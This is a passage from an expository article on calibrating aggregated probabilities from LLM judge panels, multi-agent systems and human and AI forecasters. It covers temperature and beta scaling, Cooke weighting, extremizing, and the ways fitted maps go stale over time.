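A fuller test would swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs, along with their votes and labels, then refit and rescore everything. If the labels were all the same, the accuracy of the full JudgeBench panel should return to about 74%, and its log loss should be between 0.36 and 0.57, the range for a calibrated aggregate with that accuracy. If Li's results are genuine, they should hardly change. For the five copies, the recoded fit gives a corrected probability of about 71% and a log loss of 0.61.

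An older study of similar design found no jump in accuracy after calibration. In *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, Chandler, Surve and Su (2024) gave language models several prompts that asked whether a summary contained factual errors, and combined the yes-or-no answers with 16 methods, including Dawid–Skene. They then applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and two binning methods. Calibration changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while Platt scaling greatly reduced the ECE. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true cases and the accuracy on false ones, so using it would also have revealed a data set with only one kind of label.

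### What Li's data still show

The vote share and the independent-votes rule give the better response the same probability whichever response is coded as yes, so their uncorrected log losses, accuracy and Brier scores don't depend on the coding. The full panel's overconfidence on JudgeBench is therefore real, even if the corrected results turn out to be wrong.

Temperature scaling also treats yes and no alike, so its results should be valid too. It lowered the log loss of the full panel's independent-votes aggregate from 1.219 to 0.545 on JudgeBench, from 0.411 to 0.229 on RewardBench and from 0.777 to 0.378 on LLMBar. Its single constant removed 44% to 55% of the log loss without changing any verdict.

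Even after temperature scaling, the full panel has a higher log loss than the three most accurate judges have without any correction (0.545 against 0.501 on JudgeBench, and 0.229 against 0.200 on RewardBench). This makes the case for keeping every judge look much weaker. Li chose the three judges on the calibration split, so the comparison is fair to the full panel. A better way to combine all the votes might reverse the result, but beta calibration alone probably couldn't. It receives the same aggregate as temperature scaling, and a panel scored on randomly ordered pairs gives it little asymmetry to correct.

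Temperature scaling improved the vote share's log loss on RewardBench but not on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the log loss was 0.568 before scaling and 0.570 after, so the vote share may already have been close to calibrated, like that of the AI annotators in one of Singer and colleagues' tests. On RewardBench, scaling lowered the log loss from 0.348 to 0.263. The vote share there was underconfident, since it was at least 90% on only 6% of pairs, although the majority was right on 90% of all pairs.

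### Panels whose members talk to each other

In many AI systems, the members of a panel see each other's answers before they give their own final answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, studied how this affects confidence. They tested five arrangements (independent answers, a debate, a chain, a hub with spokes, and a tree) on five sets of questions, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The panel gives its most common answer, and the task is to estimate the probability that this answer is right. The label is whether the panel was right, which varies from case to case, so the problem with Li's labels can't arise here.

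When models answered the mathematics problems independently, the vote share was underconfident. Models that made mistakes tended to give different wrong answers, so an answer with a modest share of the votes could still be very reliable. The vote share was overconfident when models answered TruthfulQA in a chain, because one model's false answer could lead others to give the same answer.

The table gives averages over the five question sets. ECE is in percentage points, and AUROC, the ranking measure, is on a scale of 0 to 100.

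| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 72.8 |
| Vote share + Platt scaling | 8.2 | 72.8 |
| Vote share + isotonic regression | 7.7 | 71.7 |
| Vote share + scaling-binning | 7.0 | 72.6 |
| Language model asked how confident to be in the answer | 22.5–23.8 | 70.6–71.7 |
| Logistic regression on votes and features of the disagreement | 7.1 | 73.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' graph method | 5.6 | 83.6 |

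The maps removed more than half of the calibration error. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a simple map helps an AI panel, although Huang and colleagues didn't test beta calibration. Scaling-binning, which fits a smooth curve and then averages its output within bins, did slightly better than the other two. The gain varied a lot. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 18.0 to 2.9 points on the mathematics problems, but only from 11.7 to 10.0 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

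None of the maps improved the ranking. Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged at 72.8, and the other two lowered it slightly because they merge some scores.

The graph method tries to distinguish panels whose models agree because they copied each other from panels whose models agree independently. For each question, it builds two graphs of the same models, one after they have communicated and one from a separate run in which they answered independently. Some links record which models could see each other's answers and how often models succeeded or failed together on similar training questions. Others connect models from the same family or models that gave the same answer. A neural network then compares the two graphs and estimates the probability that the panel's answer is right.

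Most of the improvement in ranking comes from knowing how the models are connected, and comparison with independent answers adds little. Gradient-boosted decision trees, given only summary figures for each panel, had an AUROC of 74.8. A version of the graph method that used only the network after communication had 81.3. Adding the independent run raised this by 0.6, less than the variation between repeated runs. Since the independent run requires every model to answer each question again, the version without it may be better for many users.

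The method also worked on arrangements it had not seen. When Huang and colleagues trained it on four arrangements and tested it on the fifth, its average ECE rose only from 5.6 to 6.6 points, while that of the logistic regression on votes and disagreement rose from 7.1 to 15.8. They ran this test only on trained methods, not on Platt scaling or isotonic regression. But a map fitted to independent answers would presumably do badly on a chain, where the same vote share can mean something different.

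For each question, they then chose the arrangement whose answer had the highest estimated probability of being right. This gave an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best single arrangement. Choosing by vote share did no better than the best single arrangement.

### Weighting models by their stated probabilities

Another approach changes the aggregation rule instead of correcting its output. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) borrowed a method Roger Cooke developed for combining the opinions of human experts. Each model states a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. On a set of seed questions with known answers, the analyst computes each model's average log score, which is minus its log loss. Each model's weight is proportional to the exponential of this score, and the aggregate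 is the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

The exponential of a model's average log score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a log loss of 0.605, Gemini 3 Flash 0.778 and GPT-5.4 1.151, or geometric means of 55%, 46% and 32%. Weights proportional to these means would be about 41%, 35% and 24%. The weaker models still have influence, but a model that is often confidently wrong loses influence even if its accuracy is good.

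Zheng and Zhang calculated separate weights for each subject, using 20% of the questions as seeds and testing on the rest. They repeated this for five random splits. They tested a panel of the three models above and a larger panel that added four others, including DeepSeek-v3.2 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20b. The table shows the results for the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated probability above 70%, and the table gives these errors as a share of all questions.

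| Aggregate | Accuracy | Log loss | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 88.0% | 0.601 | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.645 | 5.0% |
| Plain average | 83.8% | 0.636 | 1.8% |
| Cooke's weights | 87.8% | 0.558 | 1.8% |

Cooke's weights did clearly better than the majority vote or the plain average, but the panel was no more accurate than its best member. It did give better probabilities than Claude alone, with a lower log loss and about half as many confident errors. With three strong models, the methods differed less, and on the easier MMLU questions the majority vote had the best accuracy and log loss.

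For the three-model panel on MMLU-Pro, Cooke's weights had a lower log loss than the majority vote (0.485 against 0.583) but a higher expected calibration error (11.4 points against 5.1). The weighted average is probably underconfident, since averages of probabilities usually are and this one makes few confident errors. Zheng and Zhang did not apply a calibration map afterwards. The natural next step would be to fit a beta map, with a and b above 1, on further questions with known answers, but small seed sets already reduced accuracy. For the seven-model panel, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 85.9% with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty.

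### Calibrating each model separately

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that a panel of calibrated models can be miscalibrated when the models' beliefs are positively correlated. In Wang's account, each model's best report under the Brier score is then too low for events that happen less than half the time, and so is the average of the reports. In a simulation with five models and an event that happens 30% of the time, the panel missed 7.25 times as many events as it would have if each model had reported its belief.

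The conclusion is right, but Wang's argument for it doesn't work. Wang assumes that each model's belief is calibrated and that the plain average of the beliefs is the correct probability. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that an average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, so both assumptions can hold only if all the models always agree. Also, because the Brier score is proper, a calibrated model can't improve its expected score by reporting less than its belief.

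The theorem predicts underconfidence, whereas Wang describes a general underestimate. Calibrated forecasts average to the base rate across cases, so the panel's mean forecast does too. Wang reports an average bias of −0.375 in the simulation, which can't be the average over all cases. If the event happens 30% of the time, even a panel that always forecasts 0% is only 0.30 too low on average.

Wang's experiments on real data used five classifiers, not language models, to detect network attacks and credit card fraud. Each classifier used a random 60% of the measurements. Their outputs still had average correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, though accurate classifiers agree partly because their predictions are correct. Wang compared ways of weighting the classifiers, mainly by the share of attacks or frauds they missed, and did not fit a calibration map to the combined probabilities.

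## Forecasts of real events

An analyst who combines forecasts of real events has no calibration split until the outcomes are known, and by then the questions and often the forecasters have changed. A panel that checks medical answers can have one within days, because a doctor can look the answers up. The direction of the correction is also less certain for forecasts, because pushing an average away from 50% helps when forecasters have separate evidence but makes a shared mistake worse.

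### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting, who proved that an average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, also proposed a correction. Their beta-transformed linear pool first takes a weighted average of the forecasts and then bends it:

p = H(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

The weights sum to 1, and H(x) is the share of a beta distribution that lies below x. If the distribution's two shape parameters, α and β, are both 1, H leaves the average unchanged. If both are 2, H(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which moves 80% to 89.6%.

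Beta calibration uses the ratio of two beta curves instead. The table compares one map of each kind, chosen to be equally steep at 50%.

| Average | Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 2 | Beta calibration, a = b = 1.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.90% |

The beta-transformed pool and beta calibration differ mainly near 0 and 1, where the pool moves forecasts closer to the extremes. If an event forecast at 99% fails to happen, the forecast adds 8.1 to the log loss after the pool's correction and 6.9 after beta calibration.

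Gneiting and Ranjan describe the beta-transformed pool as "flexibly dispersive", meaning it can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. For the five judges who repeat one opinion, α = β = 0.126 turns 98.6% back into 70%. The same curve turns 99.998% into 87% instead of the correct 90%, so it corrects for the copying only approximately. The beta transform is also a little harder to fit, because α and β need a general optimization routine instead of a logistic regression.

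### Correcting forecasters or correcting the average

An analyst can correct each person's forecast before combining them, or correct the combined forecast. Researchers compared the two orders on data from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), a project that collected forecasts from volunteers through a website. They used 176 resolved questions of the form "Will X happen by date Y?", such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. At least one of these questions was answered by 1,401 volunteers.

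The researchers corrected the forecasts with the linear-in-log-odds map, which is beta calibration with a = b. They fitted its two constants on 90% of the questions, scored the result on the other 10%, and repeated this until every question had been used for testing. The plain average of the probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.153.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the plain average |
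|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Same, with a separate map for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The researchers concluded that it is best to correct the individual forecasts first and then average them on the log-odds scale. But on that scale the order makes no difference if every forecast is corrected with the same two constants. Correcting a forecast with log-odds x gives ax + c, and the average of the corrected values is a times the average of x, plus c, which is also the result of averaging the raw log-odds and then correcting. So the third method's advantage over the first comes from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities, and correcting the aggregate afterward can achieve all of it.

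Separate maps for each person improved the average score slightly, but on 131 of the 176 questions they did worse than a single map for everyone. Many volunteers had answered only a few questions, so there was little data for fitting their individual maps.

Averaging probabilities after correcting them distorts the fitted correction. The averaging pulls the corrected probabilities back towards the middle, so the fit compensates with an exaggerated correction that turns an individual forecast of 50% into 10%.

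The best single map had a = b = 1.16 and c = −0.70. It stretches the log-odds slightly, then halves the odds of every event. An average of 50% becomes 33%, 80% becomes 71%, and 20% becomes 9%. Most of the events never happened, and the volunteers had overestimated the chance of change. The map therefore corrects a bias towards yes much more than it corrects underconfidence, and it would fail on questions with the opposite wording. For "Will X still be true on date Y?", the right value of c would be +0.70, which turns a 50% forecast into 67%.

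*A normative model for Bayesian combination of subjective probability estimates* gives a theoretical reason for correcting individual forecasts. It models people's stated probabilities with beta distributions, which leads to the beta calibration formula. An analyst should then average the corrected log-odds if all the forecasters have the same evidence, and add them if the errors are independent and the base rate is 50%. Most groups fall between these two cases, so the average needs a multiplier estimated from data.

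### Extremizing

Forecasting researchers call this multiplier the extremizing factor. Extremizing an average means pushing it away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1. Raising the odds to the power d is the same as beta calibration with a = b = d and c = 0. With d = 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, as in the earlier example of two independent forecasters.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) explain why averaged probabilities tend to need moving towards 0 or 1. Their first reason is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, but random error leads half the forecasters to say 99% and the other half 80%. The two errors are about the same size on the log-odds scale, so averaging the log-odds gives about 95%. Averaging the probabilities gives 89.5%, because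 there is far more room for error below 95% than above it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this the end-of-scale effect and links it to people's general reluctance to state probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The second reason is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone who has seen a tenth of the evidence should stay fairly close to 50%, but ten such people with different evidence can together justify much more confidence than any of them has alone. This affects the median and the average log-odds as well as the average probability. Random error doesn't bias the median, so Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing the corrections the median and the average need can help separate the two effects.

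Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested extremizing on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized average of log-odds had a better Brier score than the plain average, the median and the beta-transformed linear pool.

### When extremizing backfires

Squaring the odds of a 60% average turns it into 69.2%. This improves the Brier score only if events with a 60% average happen more than 64.6% of the time, the midpoint of the two numbers. On questions where a popular belief is wrong, the average is often on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing moves it further from the truth. If the event doesn't happen, going from 60% to 69.2% raises the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.48.

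Pushing away from 50% can also be the wrong direction. Suppose events of a certain type happen 20% of the time, and the forecasters' average for one of them is 30%. Their evidence has raised the probability, so if they hold separate evidence, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. Extremizing away from 50% with d = 2 lowers it to 16%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a version that pushes away from the historical base rate instead:

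corrected log-odds = base-rate log-odds + d × (average log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

This gives 42% in the example. It is beta calibration again, with a = b = 2 and c = 1.39. An analyst who fits c on past questions therefore adjusts forecasts in the right direction without working out the base rate, as long as the base rate stays the same.

The same article warns that the freedom to choose the factor makes it easier to find a good result by chance. In one informal comparison on yes-or-no questions, a large factor did not beat simpler methods, and a factor of 1.5, tried next, did best. Two attempts on one set of questions are weak evidence for 1.5, but they show that a factor taken from one study can be too strong for another crowd. Forecasters who can see each other's predictions share more information, so their aggregate needs less extremizing.

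Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, ask when to extremize an average and when to "anti-extremize" it, meaning to move it towards the middle. Anti-extremizing makes sense if each forecaster is overconfident and they share their mistakes, because averaging removes little of an error that everyone makes.

Another method needs no data from past questions. Forecasters give their own probability and guess the average forecast of the others. The guesses help to reveal the group's shared assumptions, so the analyst can estimate the group's starting point and push the average away from it instead of from 50%. In experimental prediction tasks, this improved calibration even when the shared starting point was biased.

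### AI forecasters

In an early test of a panel of AI forecasters, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus to twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, within 48 hours of each question opening. Each model answered three times, and the median was the aggregate forecast. The aggregate was more accurate than always forecasting 50%, and its accuracy was not statistically different from that of 925 human forecasters.

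The models' average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the questions resolved almost evenly between yes and no. Correcting this bias towards yes with the beta map would require a c below zero, as it did for the ACES volunteers. But 31 questions are too few to fit a map reliably.

Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their answers. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but the average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

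A much larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It used ForecastBench, which continually collects unresolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and data series. The data included 22,162 yes-or-no questions, many of them parts of a larger question, with AI forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026. Not every model had answered every question, so the researchers arranged 70 models in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions.

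One experiment tested whether two weaker models could match the strongest one in their group. For every pair of weaker models, two weights were fitted on half of the questions, and Brier scores and ECEs were computed on the other half. Learned linear pooling multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. Learned log-odds pooling does the same with log-odds. The weights need not add up to 1, so each rule combines and recalibrates in one step. The table covers all 1,121 pairs and includes three rules with no fitted weights.

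| Rule | Matches or beats the strongest model on Brier score | Matches or beats both members on Brier score | Matches or beats both members on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 28.1% | 95.7% | 62.9% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 7.5% | 91.2% | 51.5% |
| Plain average | 6.2% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Average of log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% | 41.9% |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by 1.12 | 3.9% | 54.0% | 37.5% |

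Plain averaging usually gave a better Brier score than either model alone, but usually not a better ECE. Even slight extremizing made all three results worse than the unadjusted average of log-odds. The fixed factor of 1.12 comes from theoretical work on combining two forecasts without knowing how their information overlaps. These pairs evidently had less separate information than the factor allows for, or were already overconfident.

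The right correction varies between groups. In log-odds pooling, the sum of the two weights acts as the extremizing factor. For the best pair in each of the 16 groups, the sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58. It was above 1 in nine groups and below 1 in seven, and in several it was so close to 1 that the pair needed almost no correction. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, nine groups remained, and their sums were all between 0.65 and 0.85. The best pairs in those groups were overconfident on average, so extremizing would have made them worse.

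Linear pooling probably did better than log-odds pooling because it can lower every probability. If the weights add to 0.68, two forecasts of 60% become 41%. Log-odds pooling without a constant can't, because it always leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50%. In one group of nine models, linear pooling beat log-odds pooling on all 28 pairs, and the best pair's Brier score was 0.152 compared with 0.173. Log-odds pooling with a constant, the natural extension of the ACES method, might have closed much of the gap, but Peng and colleagues didn't test it.

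Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the success of the pairs. They applied Platt scaling on log-odds to each weaker model separately and picked the best result in each group. It matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only two, so combining models added a gain that recalibrating the weaker models did not. They did not recalibrate the strongest model, though, and doing so might have removed part of the pairs' advantage over it. They also chose the best pair in each group by its score on the evaluation half, which biases the comparison in the pairs' favor, and they describe the comparison as retrospective.

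Adding more models helped little. With linear pooling, some combination matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with either four or five. One reason could be that the models draw on much the same information. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aitchison and colleagues in which forecasts from the most advanced models were often highly correlated, while somewhat weaker but more varied models contributed more new information. By the reasoning behind extremizing, a panel of only the most advanced models should therefore get a smaller extremizing factor than a mixed one.

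Accuracy also varies with the subject of the questions. The strongest models in the different groups had Brier scores between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance, where they did hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A single calibration map fitted to both kinds of question would probably leave the finance forecasts overconfident and the politics forecasts underconfident.

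### Whether a fitted map lasts

Peng and colleagues split their questions at random, so they tested the weights on new questions from the same period, with the same models. In practice, an analyst fits a map on past questions and applies it to later ones, often with newer models.

The published weights suggest that weights fitted on earlier questions can go badly wrong on later ones. For the best pair under linear pooling, the two weights add up to between 0.99 and 1.06 in seven of the 16 groups, and to between 0.66 and 0.80 in the other nine. The seven groups are exactly those that include Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Each group includes only the questions that all its members answered, so these seven cover late 2025 onwards. Weights fitted on the earlier groups would have lowered the later forecasts by a fifth to a third, when those forecasts needed almost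 no correction.

This comparison is indirect, because the groups contain different models and the weights belong to pairs that won on the evaluation half. It also doesn't show whether the models or the questions changed, though the old correction would have been wrong for the new forecasts in either case. Some ForecastBench questions are about combinations of events, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in one but not the other. At most one of these two outcomes can happen, so a period with many such questions has a lower base rate and calls for lower probabilities, even if the models are the same.

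A change in the base rate can increase log loss far more than noise in the fit does. Suppose an analyst fits a map on questions where 20% of events happen and uses it on questions where half do. The fitted c is then too low by 1.39, so an event that should get 50% gets 20%. This adds 0.22 to the expected log loss, about 15 times as much as fitting three constants on 100 cases adds. Shifting c would fix this, but a forecaster doesn't know what share of next year's events will happen.

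Fitting a calibration map to resolved questions adds another bias, because a question can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at its deadline. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and 20 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, ten questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no. An analyst who fits the map to the resolved questions at that point would conclude that the answer is always yes. The calibration split should contain only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early. Its questions will then be older than those in current use by at least the typical time from opening to deadline.

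AI models bring a further problem because their knowledge stops at a certain date. Peng and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Dai and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, on the decline of language models' forecasting accuracy over time. If a model's stated confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy, a calibration map fitted soon after its release will correct too little as time passes. Models that search for current news should have less of this problem.

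Splitting the questions by date tests the map more realistically than splitting them at random. The analyst fits the map on questions that closed before a cutoff date, scores it on questions that opened afterwards, and repeats this with several cutoffs to see how quickly the benefit fades. When few questions have resolved, a map with one or two constants is safer than one with all three. If the raw aggregate scores better than the corrected one on the later questions, the map is out of date or was fitted to too little data, and the raw aggregate is the better choice until more questions resolve.

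The split between fitting and test data also has to keep related questions together. In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues divided the parts of combination questions at random, so one part could help to fit the weights while another tested them. Forecasts about different countries' stock markets in the same week are also related, since one shock can decide them all. The 176 ACES questions are a small sample, however many volunteers answered them, because all the forecasts on a question share one outcome. On these questions, the 95% interval for the improvement from correcting the plain average ran from 8.8% to 35.4%.
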